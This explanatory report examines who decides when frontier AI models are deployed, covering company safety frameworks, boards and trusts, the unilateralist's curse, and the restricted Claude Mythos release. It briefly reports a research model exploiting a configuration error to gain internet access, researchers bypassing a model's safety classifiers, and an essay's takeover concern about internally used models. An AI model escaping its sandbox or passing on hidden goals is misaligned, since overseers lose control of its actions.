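# Who should decide when powerful AI systems are deployed, and how AI developers treat employees who dissent

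## What is a deployment decision, and who makes it today?

A deployment decision is a decision to put an AI model into use or to expand its existing use. The new users may be the developer's own staff, a few chosen customers, or anyone with an internet connection. The companies that train the most capable models usually make this decision themselves. These companies are known as frontier developers and include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

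Developers came to make deployment decisions by default. When Solaiman (2023) surveyed five years of releases in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, developers largely set the terms of each one, and no standards body existed to do so instead. The developer probably understands the system best, which is a reason to leave the decision with it, but Solaiman also pointed out that foreseeing a model's effects takes many kinds of expertise, which one organisation rarely has. Kembery, Bucknall and Simpson (2024), in *Model Access should be a Key Concern in AI Governance*, added that a company may have little incentive to be careful where care conflicts with its duties to investors. They also worried about too much caution, because tight control over access can centralise power and delay safety research.

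Employees see a model, its test results and the arguments about it before anyone else does, and some of them conclude that their company is making a mistake. What they can do about it, and what they lose by doing it, affects how much everyone else finds out.

### One model, stage by stage

A developer makes a series of separate choices when it releases a model. Kembery and colleagues break each choice into three parts: which group gets access, to which parts of the model, and for what kind of use. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI launched in September 2026, is a useful example because OpenAI documented much of its release process.

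Training adjusts the numbers, called parameters or weights, that make up a model. As training ends, the developer decides whether to continue training, shelve the model or prepare it for use. Research leaders and executives normally make this decision among themselves, and they can reverse it, for example by resuming paused training. On 18 August 2026, OpenAI disclosed in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* preliminary evidence that Astra might have reached a dangerous level of hacking skill. That month it also halted a large training run, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*.

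But a model can affect the outside world before anyone decides to deploy it. In September, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026), OpenAI's monitors caught a research model exploiting a configuration error to gain limited internet access. The company paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October. OpenAI has since argued, in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward. That would move the first serious decision well ahead of any release.

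The next stage is internal deployment, when the developer's own staff or systems start using the model. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report that accompanied the launch, Astra first had to pass alignment tests, which check roughly whether a model does what its developer intends and stays within its permissions. OpenAI then restricted its use for a period before making it more widely available to staff as a coding agent. Automated monitors watched its work and could page a human to stop it. The company can withdraw a model from its staff at any moment, but it can't as easily undo what the model has already done, such as adding code to the company's own systems.

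Developers need not tell anyone outside the company about any of this. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a primer on the subject, found that governance of internal deployment appeared to be absent. A year later, *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) still found only limited external oversight, even as developers increasingly used internally deployed models to automate AI research. It proposed that developers disclose what these models can do, how staff use them, what safeguards apply and who is in charge.

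Outside testing usually happens between internal use and launch. The developer chooses who can test the model, what they see and for how long, and it can end their access at any time. The testers may be private firms or government bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute. They may not be able to test the version that customers eventually get. Before the launch of GPT-5.5 in April 2026, OpenAI reported that its final safeguards blocked every verified serious attempt to misuse the model for hacking. The UK institute was unable to test those final safeguards properly, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026), so the public had to rely on OpenAI's own report.

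In a restricted release, the developer selects the first customers. OpenAI opened Astra on 3 September to "a limited set of organizations", according to a statement quoted in Willison's *GPT‑6 Astra* (2026). Ruberry's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) reported that only businesses would have it at first. Developers can also restrict access for longer. Futurum Group's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra* notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each reserve their most cyber-capable configurations for vetted users. Anthropic's limited release of Claude Mythos Preview is the best-known case. Because the model stays on the developer's servers, the developer can revoke access. Solaiman cautioned that the developer cannot fully see whether approved users share their screens or passwords.

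General release opens the model to ordinary customers through an app, or through a programming interface (API) that lets other companies' software send it requests. Business customers and subscribers on the $100 and $200 monthly plans began to receive Astra a day after the first group, according to Hall (2026), in *OpenAI releasing major upgrade to ChatGPT and Codex with GPT-6 Astra*, and OpenAI promised it to its other paying users within days. By contrast, OpenAI released GPT-2, an early language model, in four sizes over nine months of 2019 while it and outside partners studied the risks. Solaiman estimated that substantial research on social effects takes at least weeks and sometimes years. A one-day gap may help a company manage demand or catch an obvious fault, but it is too short for that kind of research.

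The developer still decides at this stage, and it may decide to wait. EconoTimes reported that OpenAI held back a later model, GPT-6.1 Astra, when it needed more time to meet its safety standards. A developer can also withdraw a hosted model after launch, but by then customers may have built products on it, and withdrawing the model doesn't remove what they have already made with it.

Astra stopped short of the last stage, open weights, in which a developer publishes the model's parameters for anyone to download. This is the only stage that nobody can reverse, because users can copy the file without limit. They can also remove the model's safety controls, and the developer can no longer see who is using it. Developers can also lose control of when the weights become public. Stability AI released its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service in 2022 and intended to publish the weights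 later, but someone leaked them after 12 days.

Publishing a model's weights cannot be undone, but that does not settle whether it is wrong, because open weights also let outsiders study the model and free them from depending on a few suppliers. In *Responsibility follows control* (2026), Dries Buytaert, who founded the web-publishing project Drupal, argues that governments should allow publication by default and block it only if release would make mass-casualty or comparable harm much easier and blocking it would meaningfully reduce the danger. But he accepts that the release of such a model could be the last moment when anyone has meaningful control over it.

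### To advise, approve, veto or inspect

Accounts of who "oversees" a release tend to conflate four powers. An adviser gives an opinion that the person in charge may ignore. An approver must consent before a step can go ahead. Someone with a veto can stop a step that would otherwise happen. An inspector examines a decision after it has been made, and may publish findings or impose a penalty.

When a release needs a committee's approval, the model isn't released if the committee never meets. A committee that has only a veto must act to stop the release, so its power depends on learning of the plan in time.

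OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* shows how one company divides these powers. A Safety Advisory Group of internal leaders recommends what safeguards a model needs, and OpenAI's leadership approves or rejects the recommendation. A committee of the board "provides oversight", which on its own could mean anything from the power to halt a launch to the right to read about it afterward. Outside testers mostly advise, so the fact that independent experts examined a model doesn't mean they could have stopped its release. Ordinary employees can at most advise, often on only a small part of the project.

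### From test result to decision

A frontier safety framework is a developer's written policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what safeguards must be in place before deployment. It is basically a set of if-then commitments, in which the required safeguards depend on what the model can do.

*Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes how OpenAI decides whether to deploy a model. The company tracks capabilities in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. In each area, a model reaches the High threshold if it could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and the Critical threshold if it could open up unprecedented new ones. High models need safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk before deployment, and Critical models also need them during development. Staff write one report on the model's capabilities and another on its safeguards. The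 Safety Advisory Group reads both, judges the remaining risk, and recommends deployment, more testing or stronger protection, but OpenAI's leadership makes the decision.

Astra was the first model OpenAI rated Critical, in this case for cybersecurity. According to the company's *Path to Astra*, the model could, with the right tools, find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. Under OpenAI's framework, a Critical rating sets stricter conditions for a release rather than stopping it. OpenAI announced the rating on 1 September and began the release two days later, after encrypting the saved copies of the model and extending its monitoring.

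Developers need a good deal of judgment to get from a test score to a deployment decision. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a companion document written to satisfy Californian and European rules, describes the company's automated tests as proxies and the finding that a model has crossed a threshold as a "holistic judgment". OpenAI treats a capability test as showing the least a model can do, since users may later find ways to get more out of it. It has also sometimes assumed that a model had crossed a threshold because it could not rule this out. These practices are sensible, and they depend heavily on the judgment of the people who apply them. The framework makes consulting outside experts optional and covers internal use only in some cases.

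The company also writes the rules it applies. OpenAI reserves the right to adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, although it promises to announce the change and check that overall risk does not meaningfully rise. In 2025 The Decoder noted reports that OpenAI had made its safety reviews much shorter; the company's head of preparedness said automation had struck "a good balance." eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reports that by August 2026 OpenAI considered its original framework, written largely in 2023, obsolete for models that can hack on their own. Revising a policy that no longer fits the technology is reasonable, but a framework that a company can revise itself binds it less firmly than a rule that someone else wrote and enforces.

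### How an employee can object

An employee who thinks a release is a mistake can start with a manager. This is the easiest step, and it may be enough if the manager agrees and has influence. A formal channel, such as a compliance office, a hotline or a safety committee, takes the objection past the manager and usually leaves a record. At OpenAI, for instance, employees can flag safety incidents for possible public disclosure, and disagreements over disclosure go to the Safety Advisory Group. At that point the matter is still inside the company, which decides what to do about it.

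Refusing work goes a step further, because the employee withholds something the company needs. For example, an engineer might decline to prepare a model for launch. An employee who resigns withdraws all their work, but also loses access to new information and any say in the next decision, and outsiders may learn nothing if the resignation is quiet.

The remaining forms of dissent share information outside the company. An employee can report to a regulator, which may have legal powers to investigate and can often keep the employee's identity confidential. Speaking publicly, in an interview or an open letter, reaches the public and the employer at the same time. Leaking documents provides evidence beyond the employee's own testimony, but it is also the most likely to break a confidentiality agreement. People combine these forms and use them in different orders. Someone may report to a regulator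 while still employed, or resign before speaking publicly.

Most employment in the United States, where OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have their headquarters, is at-will. Either side may end it at any time, and the employer may dismiss a worker for any reason the law does not forbid, or without stating one. The forbidden reasons include racial discrimination and retaliation for certain kinds of report. An employee who is dismissed after objecting to a launch can therefore challenge the dismissal only under a law or contract term that forbids firing someone for that reason. Having been right about the danger does not help. If the release was lawful and the employee objected only to a manager, there may be no such law.

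### Why outsiders depend on insiders

Outsiders can try a released model and read what its developer publishes, but they cannot see the models the developer has kept back, the results it left out or the objections it overruled. Even published results can be impossible to check. OpenAI reported that in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra drew roughly half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as its predecessor. An outsider would need OpenAI's tasks and monitors to repeat that test.

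Developers could narrow the gap between what employees and outsiders can see by giving more outsiders access. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said he would give outside safety researchers "employee level" access, but the pilot programme looked much more restrictive, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). His phrase implies that employees see things that visiting researchers normally do not.

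At the most closed end of the range, Solaiman placed systems whose existence is kept secret from everyone outside a select group within the developer, including other employees. Such a model has no customers or outside testers, so if something is wrong with it, the first warning can come only from someone in that group.

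## Should the company that built a model decide alone?

A developer with full control over its releases can withhold a model from people who want it, and can give it to people who may use it to hurt others. Most arguments about company control support one of these powers much better than the other. Anthropic used both in April 2026, when it declined to sell its most capable model, Claude Mythos Preview, to the public because of the model's skill at hacking, and instead gave it to organisations it chose.

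### Reasons to leave the decision with the developer

The developer knows the most about the model. Its staff have watched the model train and seen how it fails, and an official who reads a summary will miss things they noticed. But a release decision also depends on facts outside the laboratory, such as how quickly hospitals can repair their software, and on how much risk the public should bear, which isn't a technical question. Because the developer can share what it knows with whoever decides, its knowledge is a stronger reason to consult it first than to let it make the final decision.

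Companies can also act quickly. An article in UN Today warns that if governments write rules now, they will have to rebuild them within years because AI models improve so fast. A developer that finds a fault in a hosted model can switch it off the same day. But speed matters more for stopping a model than for launching one. A developer could keep the power to shut a model down immediately and still need someone else's consent to launch it.

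If one company decides, everyone knows whom to blame, whereas committee members can blame each other. This is an advantage only if someone outside the company can hold it responsible. Blame also comes after the harm, and a company can't pay for damage that exceeds everything it owns.

Another argument for letting the developer decide is that it owns the model. It paid for the training, and owners may normally decide whether to sell something and to whom. This is a good defence of withholding a model but a weaker one of releasing it, because ownership has never included an unlimited right to endanger other people. A lorry's owner, for example, may leave it in the garage but needs a licence to drive it on a public road.

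The best of these arguments is probably that the state can't be trusted with this control. UN Today describes policy-makers who fear that government control could give the state a monopoly over a tool this powerful and lead to tyranny. Anthropic's history gives that fear some support. The company refused to let the US military use its models for autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance, and the Pentagon then designated it a supply-chain risk, according to The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies*. A government that controlled all access could have allowed itself those uses. But a regulator or court could have the power to block a model's release without having the power to use the model.

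### Reasons to take it away

A developer collects the revenue from a release but bears only part of the damage. *Democratising AI* (2023) compares this to the Deepwater Horizon oil spill of 2010, in which a single actor's ill-considered decisions did great harm to others. The risk of losing customers or being sued should make a developer more careful where harm is easy to trace. That risk has less effect where a criminal uses a model to find a flaw in a hospital's software, because the hospital may never learn which model the criminal used.

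*Democratising AI* also predicts that fierce competition and large financial incentives will lead to rash releases. But companies can benefit from caution too. Anthropic gave up revenue by holding Mythos back, but the decision also brought it enormous attention, and Sam Altman of OpenAI called its promotion of the model "fear-based marketing". Outsiders can't easily tell caution from marketing when the same company runs the tests and writes the announcement.

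AI companies are unelected, and William Saunders, who worked on alignment at OpenAI for three years, argues that anyone making a decision with some risk of disaster should seek the broadest legitimate authority that circumstances allow. At a minimum, he wants people without a conflict of interest to take part in the decision. He doubts that people who have spent years building something and trying to make it safe can think critically about how it might go wrong.

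Saunders recalls that when OpenAI was discussing the first draft of its Preparedness Framework, a senior executive asked him, roughly, whether he couldn't imagine wanting to deploy a system rated Critical for risk. Saunders and others pressed OpenAI to commit to not releasing such systems unless it could first reduce the risk, and he credits the company with doing so. But the chief executive remained the main judge of whether a system had become safe enough. OpenAI first faced that judgment in practice with GPT-6 Astra, its first Critical model.

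A powerful AI model can harm people who did not choose it, such as customers of a bank or power company that suffers an attack the model made possible. Companies make many other decisions that affect millions of people without holding a vote, but a customer who dislikes a redesigned phone can buy another one.

Racing makes all of this worse. Saunders defines a developer as racing when it does something that would otherwise be bad for the world because it thinks its own victory would be better than a rival's. Every developer can reason this way at once. The reasoning isn't always wrong, since a careful company that drops out may leave the field to careless ones, but it depends on claims about rivals that the company has a strong motive to exaggerate. Saunders also warns against hurrying to beat a competitor without checking how close it is, which he calls racing one's own shadow. If all the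 leading developers would prefer to go slower, that is a reason to set a joint limit rather than let each decide alone.

These arguments suggest that a developer should be free to withhold a model but should need someone else's agreement before widening access. But a developer rarely withholds a model from everyone, so this division is hard to apply.

### Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

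Anthropic made an early version of Mythos Preview available to its staff on 24 February 2026. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model, the company worried that the model might damage internal systems, so it first held a 24-hour alignment review, which it had never done before. Further testing showed that the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. Outside groups, including government organisations, also tested it, but the decision to restrict it was Anthropic's.

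According to a footnote in the system card, this decision did not stem from the Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic's frontier safety framework. So the company's leaders chose restraint using their own judgment, and they could have chosen differently without breaking that policy.

On 7 April, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) announced who would get the model. The launch partners were Apple, Google, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services; the hardware makers Nvidia, Broadcom and Cisco; the security firms CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks; the bank JPMorganChase; and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also received access. Participants could use the model only for cybersecurity work, and Anthropic offered up to $100 million in usage credits, after which they would pay. Anthropic wanted defenders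 to find and repair flaws before attackers had a comparable tool.

Amazon, Google and Microsoft also sell access to Anthropic's models through their cloud services. Much of the world's software runs on their systems, so this doesn't make them bad choices. But a public body that chose its own business partners would have had to justify the selection to someone.

The defenders did get a head start. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that by early June the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, and that repairing them had become the bottleneck. The company then added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, many of them in power, water, healthcare and communications. It said a successful attack on any of them could be catastrophic, and estimated that for most of them, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Each also had to meet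 Anthropic's security requirements. The criteria are sensible, but Anthropic both wrote and applied them, and it expected hundreds of thousands of organisations and researchers to eventually need such tools.

Just Security's *The Governance Gap Mythos Exposed* accepts that Anthropic chose well but finds the episode alarming, because no regulator could have demanded the same restraint and the next company might release a model with the same capabilities. The article describes the public as "relieved—rather than protected". That description is fair, since one company's good decision is weak evidence about what others will do. The article proposes giving regulators the power to test a model and pause its deployment.

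A handful of people in a private online forum also got around the restriction on the day of the announcement, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026). *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reported that one of them was a contractor for Anthropic. The group guessed the model's location using information that hackers had taken from Mercor, an AI training company. It reportedly used the model regularly but not for attacks. Anthropic said it was investigating and had no evidence that its own systems were affected. Tech Brew (2026) pointed out that the group had access to the model before CISA, the US government's civilian cybersecurity agency, did.

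David Lindner, a security executive whom Quiroz-Gutierrez interviewed, thought a leak was nearly inevitable because thousands of people at the chosen companies probably had access. He also concluded that China must have the model, but this was a guess. The leak shows how hard it is to contain a restricted release. It is weaker evidence about who should authorise one, because a government that approved the same 50 organisations would have faced the same risk.

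Meanwhile the US government wanted to use the model too. Axios' *Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026) described talks in mid-April about using it in federal agencies, while officials were still trying to blacklist the company. At the end of the month the White House told Anthropic that it opposed a plan to give about 70 more organisations access, which would have brought the total to roughly 120. According to The Next Web, officials feared misuse and doubted that Anthropic had enough computing power to serve everyone without degrading the government's own use. The National Security Agency was already a user. The concern about computing power weakens the case for simply handing the decision to the government, because officials were protecting their own supply of the product as well as the public. Their objection seems to have delayed the expansion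 rather than prevented it, since a larger one went ahead in June, which Anthropic said followed weeks of close collaboration with the government.

On 9 June Anthropic released the same class of capability to the public in Claude Fable 5, which used classifiers (smaller AI systems) to detect risky requests and passed those requests to a weaker model. Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, went to the Glasswing partners. Three days later the government barred all foreign nationals from using either model. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the order arrived at 5:21 in the afternoon without specific details of the security concern. The company could not check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone.

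Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the order to a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable's safeguards and used it to identify some software flaws. When Anthropic repeated the exercise, several weaker models found the same flaws. Anthropic was defending its own product, but it named the rival models, so others could check the comparison. It also trained a new classifier that blocked the technique in more than 99% of cases but refused harmless requests more often.

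On 26 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick let Anthropic restore access to Mythos 5 for "certain trusted partners", according to Wingrove and Metz's *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (2026). At the administration's request, OpenAI was by then limiting its new model, GPT-5.6, to partners the government had approved. The controls on Anthropic ended on 30 June, 18 days after the order, and customers got Fable back the next day, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026).

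The June order weakens the argument that companies should decide because they act faster, since the government moved at least as fast as any company. But the developer seems to have understood the technical evidence better than the government did, which strengthens the argument that companies should decide because they have more expertise. Anthropic still said in its statement that government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a fair and transparent process set out in law, and it objected that this order did not follow one.

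Access became more orderly in the autumn. Since 6 October, organisations have been able to apply through Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, which has three tiers:

- Defense Access covers work such as analysing malicious software. Individual researchers can apply, and Anthropic aims to answer within two days.
- Red Team Access covers authorised attacks on an organisation's own systems. Applicants need evidence such as a testing accreditation, and each organisation may have up to 75 users.
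- Specialized Access covers tests of systems such as power grids. It allows up to 25 users, and Anthropic reviews every application in collaboration with the US government.

Applicants can now read the criteria in advance and, if refused, reapply after seven days. Anthropic still makes the decision for most users, and it may withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that breaks its policies. This is still a clear improvement on the private selection in April, and Anthropic gave up little control to make it.

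### The unilateralist's curse

In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models as capable as Mythos within 6 to 12 months. Once several developers have the same capability and each decides alone whether to release it, the public gets it as soon as any one of them says yes. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) shows why this leads to too many releases even if every developer is honest and wants only the common good.

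Suppose several people can each take an action that affects everybody, and each will take it if they judge it beneficial. Their judgments contain random errors. If the action is in fact harmful, most of them will probably see this, but it will still happen if just one person misjudges it badly enough. The more people there are, the more likely such an error becomes. The same thing happens in auctions, where the highest bidder is often the person who most overestimated the prize's value.

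In the mathematical version, a release has a true value *V*, and each developer's estimate is *V* plus an error. If *F*(*x*) is the probability that an error is at most *x*, a developer wrongly favours a harmful release with probability *p* = 1 − *F*(−*V*). With *N* developers whose errors are independent, the probability that at least one favours it is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*.

Take five developers whose errors follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and a release with a true value of −1. The harm is then exactly as large as a typical error in judging it. Each developer favours the release only if its error exceeds +1, which happens 16% of the time. The probability that all five get it right is 0.84 multiplied by itself five times, or about 42%, so at least one developer favours the release 58% of the time. Now let the same five judge a good release with a true value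 of +1. The results depend heavily on how many of them must agree:

| Who must favour the release | Chance that the harmful release (−1) goes ahead | Chance that the good release (+1) goes ahead |
|---|---|---|
| One developer named in advance | 16% | 84% |
| Any one of the five | 58% | Over 99% |
| A majority of the five | 3% | 97% |
| All five | 0.01% | 42% |

The last row shows the same curse in reverse. If every developer has a veto, one unduly pessimistic estimate is enough to stop a release that would have done good. Bostrom and colleagues compare this with the vetoes of the five permanent members of the United Nations Security Council. The 42% is a reason not to treat each extra veto as a pure gain in safety, as advocates of outside control sometimes do. A majority vote does better than a single developer on both kinds of release.

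The paper considers several remedies. People can pool their evidence before they decide. They can also raise their own standards by asking what the release is probably worth if they are the only one in favour. With a further assumption about how common good and bad actions are, the best threshold for acting rises from an estimate of 0.54 with two people to 1 with four. Or they can defer to a vote or an existing institution while continuing to disagree, an approach the paper calls "comply in action, defy in thought". American biologists did something similar in 1974, when they stopped work on recombinant DNA until they could agree on guidelines at the Asilomar conference the following year.

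The example depends on assumptions that real developers don't meet. The most doubtful is that their errors are independent. Leading developers use similar training methods and tests, and they hire from one another, so they may well miss the same dangers. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, the chance that at least one of the five favours the harmful release falls from 58% to about 41%, but the chance that a majority does rises from 3% to about 11%. If the errors are identical, every rule in the table gives 16% and 84%, and voting makes no difference. Voting only helps if the voters make different mistakes, and five frontier developers may be too similar for that.

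The errors may also lean in one direction, and voting protects against random error but not against a shared bias. In the model, people overestimate and underestimate equally often, but commercial pressure would push every developer toward release. If that pressure added one point to all five estimates, each would have an even chance of favouring the harmful release, and so would the majority.

Bostrom and colleagues also warn that a vote limited to those able to act leaves out anyone who considered the technology too dangerous and never built it. Such a vote may also exclude the millions of people whom the action would affect.

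The model also assumes that a release has the same value whichever developer makes it, although one developer may have far better safeguards than another. And it treats the decision as a yes or no, whereas restricted release is meant to provide some of the benefit with less of the risk.

Daniel Ellsberg's leak of the Pentagon Papers, the secret US study of the Vietnam War, is also a possible counterexample, since most colleagues with the same clearance would presumably have voted against it. Bostrom and colleagues reply that successful mavericks may be easier to remember than disastrous ones, and that a wider electorate might have voted for the leak. They also concede that the curse may do some good where people are already too deferential. This matters for employees who object to a release, since colleagues and managers already give them plenty of reasons to keep quiet.

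### Why holding a model back can be dangerous too

In the five-developer example, not releasing a model has a value of zero. This is wrong if the developer keeps using the model internally. Anthropic's staff had an early version of Mythos Preview six weeks before the company announced Project Glasswing, and 15 weeks before the public could use Fable 5.

*Beware delaying public deployment* (2026) argues that gaps between a model's internal use and its public release may be more dangerous than early release. A company could use a model that can do AI research to build a more capable successor, then use the successor to build the next. If the first model has harmful goals, or serves only a few people in the company, it can pass those goals or loyalties on. A safety check before the public release of a model capable of taking over would then come too late, because the decisive mistake would already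 have happened inside the company.

A long delay also lets people inside the company get further ahead of everyone else. They have more capable AI research assistants and advisers than any government, rival or critic, while the public forms its opinions from older models. Early release narrows that gap and gives outside safety researchers better systems to study. The author thinks that giving access only to selected partners, as Glasswing did, misses most of these benefits.

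The essay concedes several serious points to the other side. Public release can help people who want to carry out cyberattacks or build biological weapons, so a delay probably reduces misuse in the short term. Release also lets other companies use the model for their own AI research, which could speed up the whole field. The author considers this plausibly the biggest downside of early release.

For Mythos, the essay tentatively concludes that Anthropic should have released the model soon after training it. That seems too confident about the risk of misuse. The partners were finding thousands of serious flaws, and in early June Anthropic said that it did not yet have safeguards strong enough for a general release and knew of no other developer that did. A week later, it judged its own safeguards ready. The worry about internal research also still applied mostly to later models. Anthropic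 concluded in its system card that Mythos Preview could not compress two years of AI progress into one, and that AI-accelerated research did not explain the model's unusual gains. But the company was less confident in this conclusion than it had been for any earlier model, and it was judging its own work.

The essay recommends that developers not delay public release unless they also slow development and internal use. If that is right, the earlier proposal to let developers withhold models freely needs an exception. A company that withholds a model from the public while its own researchers use it to build the next one is still making a deployment decision, and internal use is where outsiders can see the least.

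## Can a board, trust or safety committee stop a release?

A developer can use a model internally for months before outsiders know it exists, so the first people who could stop it sit on the developer's own boards and committees. Their power to stop it depends largely on who appoints them and who can dismiss them. At OpenAI, a committee of the parent nonprofit may halt a release. Anthropic has a trust that chooses directors but doesn't rule on individual models. At Google, Meta and xAI, the founders have enough control to replace anyone who refuses them.

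### OpenAI's Foundation and its safety committee

OpenAI was founded in 2015 as a nonprofit, and a nonprofit still controls the business that grew out of it. In October 2025 OpenAI turned that business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public mission alongside profit. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the shares. Its control comes from a separate class of stock, which gives it the sole power to appoint the company's directors and also lets it remove them.

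OpenAI originally planned to end the nonprofit's oversight of the business, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). The attorneys general of Delaware and California pressed it to change this plan. Under Delaware law, the attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity". Both attorneys general eventually agreed not to oppose the restructuring, in return for conditions.

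The most important condition for releases concerns the Safety and Security Committee of the Foundation's board, which can demand extra safeguards or halt a release even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would permit the release. The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, may attend the company's board meetings but cannot be one of its directors. When the company's directors decide a question of safety or security, they may consider only the mission, not shareholders' returns.

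In its memorandum with the California Attorney General (2025), OpenAI also promised that the committee would have "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. This is stronger than the oversight role in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, because a release would be blocked unless the committee approved it. The precise terms are in a contract between the Foundation and the company, which OpenAI had to give to the attorney general but not to the public.

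*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) points out that OpenAI's leaders may also decide without hearing from the internal Safety Advisory Group. That group, which sees the evidence early, can only advise. The board can reverse the leaders' decision, but it depends on someone to bring it the evidence.

The Foundation's board could weaken the committee later, but it would have to notify California's attorney general before any material change to the committee's authority, and give at least 21 days' notice before consenting to a change of control or giving up its sole right to appoint directors. The attorney general has no automatic veto. But the notice gives time to object, the state can hire experts at the Foundation's expense to review the major transactions, and OpenAI has agreed that a San Francisco court will settle disputes.

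Campaigners who had fought the restructuring were partly satisfied. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) counted 20 concessions and called the result a substantial improvement on the first proposal, though still contrary to OpenAI's charitable mission. Page Hedley, a former employee who helped organise the campaign, considered the mission-only rule a "silver lining", according to *The end of OpenAI's nonprofit era*. Another critic, Robert Weissman, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory" because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. Outsiders can't tell a committee that wins changes in private from one that never objects, so the lack of evidence supports his claim less than it seems to, but it still gives the public little reason for confidence.

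### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, with an unusual addition called the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Its trustees have no financial stake in the company, serve one-year terms and elect their own successors. They hold a special class of stock that lets them choose some of Anthropic's directors. When Anthropic announced the arrangement in 2023, the Trust could choose one of five directors, and it was due to gain the power to choose a majority as time passed and the company raised more money. Its choices have included Jay Kreps, who co-founded the software company Confluent, and Reed Hastings, who co-founded Netflix.

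The Trust can therefore change who runs Anthropic, but it has no veto over a model. To stop a release, it would have to persuade the directors or replace them, and replacing directors usually takes longer than launching a model. However, under the version of the Responsible Scaling Policy that Stelling and colleagues examined, the Trust received each deployment decision and the supporting safety report before deployment.

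A large enough supermajority of stockholders can also change the Trust or its powers without the trustees' consent. Anthropic described the structure as an experiment and included this provision as a failsafe. The required majority rises as the Trust gains power, but Anthropic did not give the figures in its announcement. Investors might therefore remove the Trust's powers if it cost them a great deal of money. How likely this is depends on the required majority and on how much of the voting stock belongs to founders and staff who would defend the Trust.

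The Trust had even less say over the Responsible Scaling Policy. In version 2.2, from May 2025, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer made the main decisions about capabilities and safeguards. The policy allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if another developer reached the same dangerous capability without equivalent protection, on the grounds that Anthropic would then add little to the total risk. The board approved changes to the policy and had to consult the Trust, but the Trust had no vote.

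Anthropic replaced that version in February 2026 with one that dropped an earlier promise to pause training unilaterally if safeguards fell behind. One argument for the change is that a pause by one company may achieve little if its rivals carry on. But a trustee who disagreed could not act directly and would have had to rely on the directors the Trust had chosen.

### Founder control at Google, Meta and xAI

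Google bought the AI laboratory DeepMind in 2014. DeepMind's leaders then spent years negotiating for a more independent legal structure, until Google ended the talks in 2021. Google's parent company, Alphabet, now owns all of Google DeepMind, and Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, together hold just over half of Alphabet's votes. Google DeepMind's safety framework refers to "appropriate corporate governance bodies", but Stelling and colleagues could not tell whether these bodies advise or decide.

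Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chairman and chief executive, owns roughly an eighth of the company but controls about three-fifths of the votes, because most of his shares carry ten votes each. Other shareholders can't remove him or elect directors he opposes. Meta has fairly clear written procedures for deciding whether a model may go ahead, but Zuckerberg can replace the people who apply them.

Elon Musk controls xAI, which gave up its status as a public benefit corporation in 2024. Stelling and colleagues give two examples of how little its safety policy constrained the company. A draft of the policy set specific limits for dangerous capabilities. Grok 4, released in July 2025, exceeded the draft's limits on hacking tests, and the final policy, published in August, left those limits out. xAI also released Grok 4 without a model card, the report that normally accompanies a model, although it had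 promised to share its test results.

A controlling founder can ignore shareholders and delay a profitable release, and no activist investor can force a change of mind. But the decision then depends on one person's judgment, and that person may have staked a fortune and a reputation on winning.

### What the written policies promise

Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI, a risk-management organisation, assessed the written commitments in 12 companies' frontier safety frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They scored each criterion from 0% (absent) to 100% (exemplary), giving more credit for a firm "we will" than for "we may consider". Two researchers split the initial scoring, and two others checked all 780 scores for consistency. The criteria cover four equally weighted areas: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them and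 governing the whole process.

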